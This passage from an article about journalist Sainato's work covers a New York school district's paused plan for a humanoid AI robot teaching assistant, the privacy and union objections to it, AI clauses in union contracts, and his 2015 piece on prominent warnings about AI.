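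The best-known complaint was about the manufacturer. Melinda Person, the president of New York State United Teachers, said that a company "associated with sex dolls" did not belong in classrooms. On July 27 she asked state officials for enforceable limits on AI in schools, with extra protections against humanoid robots. Realbotix replied that Sally was a "newly manufactured, purpose-built educational unit" with no modified hardware, according to NPR's *New York school pauses plan to deploy humanlike AI robot teacher*. It acknowledged having a sister company, Intima, that owns a stake in the sex doll maker RealDoll, but said the two had separate staff, factories and products. The connection is real and understandably upset people, but little can be inferred from it about what the robot would do in a classroom.

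The concerns about privacy and teaching were more substantial. The district said Sally would not collect personal information, make recordings or send data to Realbotix. The company said any information linked to students would be encrypted and under the district's control, which implies that such information might exist. The two statements may refer to different products, since students would have to log in to use the avatar. Either way, parents had reason to want the details in writing.

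Betty Rosa, the state education commissioner, found a similar problem with the robot's role. The district had told her staff that the robot would not deliver instruction, but in a July 24 letter she pointed out that a recent presentation to the school board had called it a "tutoring platform." She said she remained concerned about the effect of a humanoid robot in a high school classroom and that her department would monitor the plan.

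The district put the pilot on hold that same day. Beam (2026), in *Salamanca City Central School District puts robotic AI-teaching assistant on hold*, reported that the district cited the need for "enhanced student data privacy agreements" with the state. Post Journal's *Salamanca pauses use of educational robot* (2026) attributed the decision to widespread criticism. Both explanations are plausible, since the criticism was partly about privacy. The district described the hold as a pause and was still defending the purchase on July 28. Without a pilot, there was no evidence about whether Sally would have helped anyone learn.

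Unions elsewhere have begun to settle complaints about consultation, like the teachers', by contract. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* reported that the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, had between 85 and 90 contracts with AI provisions. Workers at the video game company ZeniMax won a rule requiring management to notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools. A similar clause would have given the Salamanca teachers a say before the board voted, though most American workers have no union to negotiate one for them.

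### The 2015 article and Sainato's own views

Sainato had written about AI as early as August 2015, a year before his disputed political columns. That month, the Observer published his article about warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates. They worried that machines might become more capable than people and escape human control.

The later articles are about a different problem. In the Amazon stories, the company is firmly in control of the technology, and workers object to how it uses that control. A barcode scanner and a running count are enough to enforce a quota of 1,800 packages an hour, so the machines don't have to be very capable. The evidence also changed from predictions by Hawking, Musk and Gates to Cummings's description of her own job. Someone could take both problems seriously, and nothing in the later articles suggests that Sainato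 had changed his mind about the first.

Sainato does not appear to have stated a view of AI in public. His choice of subjects suggests an interest in how employers use technology, but the opinions of Patel, Person and the Amazon workers are not necessarily his. Technology is also not his main subject. Among the articles in the journalist.net profile, only the one about Salamanca covers technology at work.
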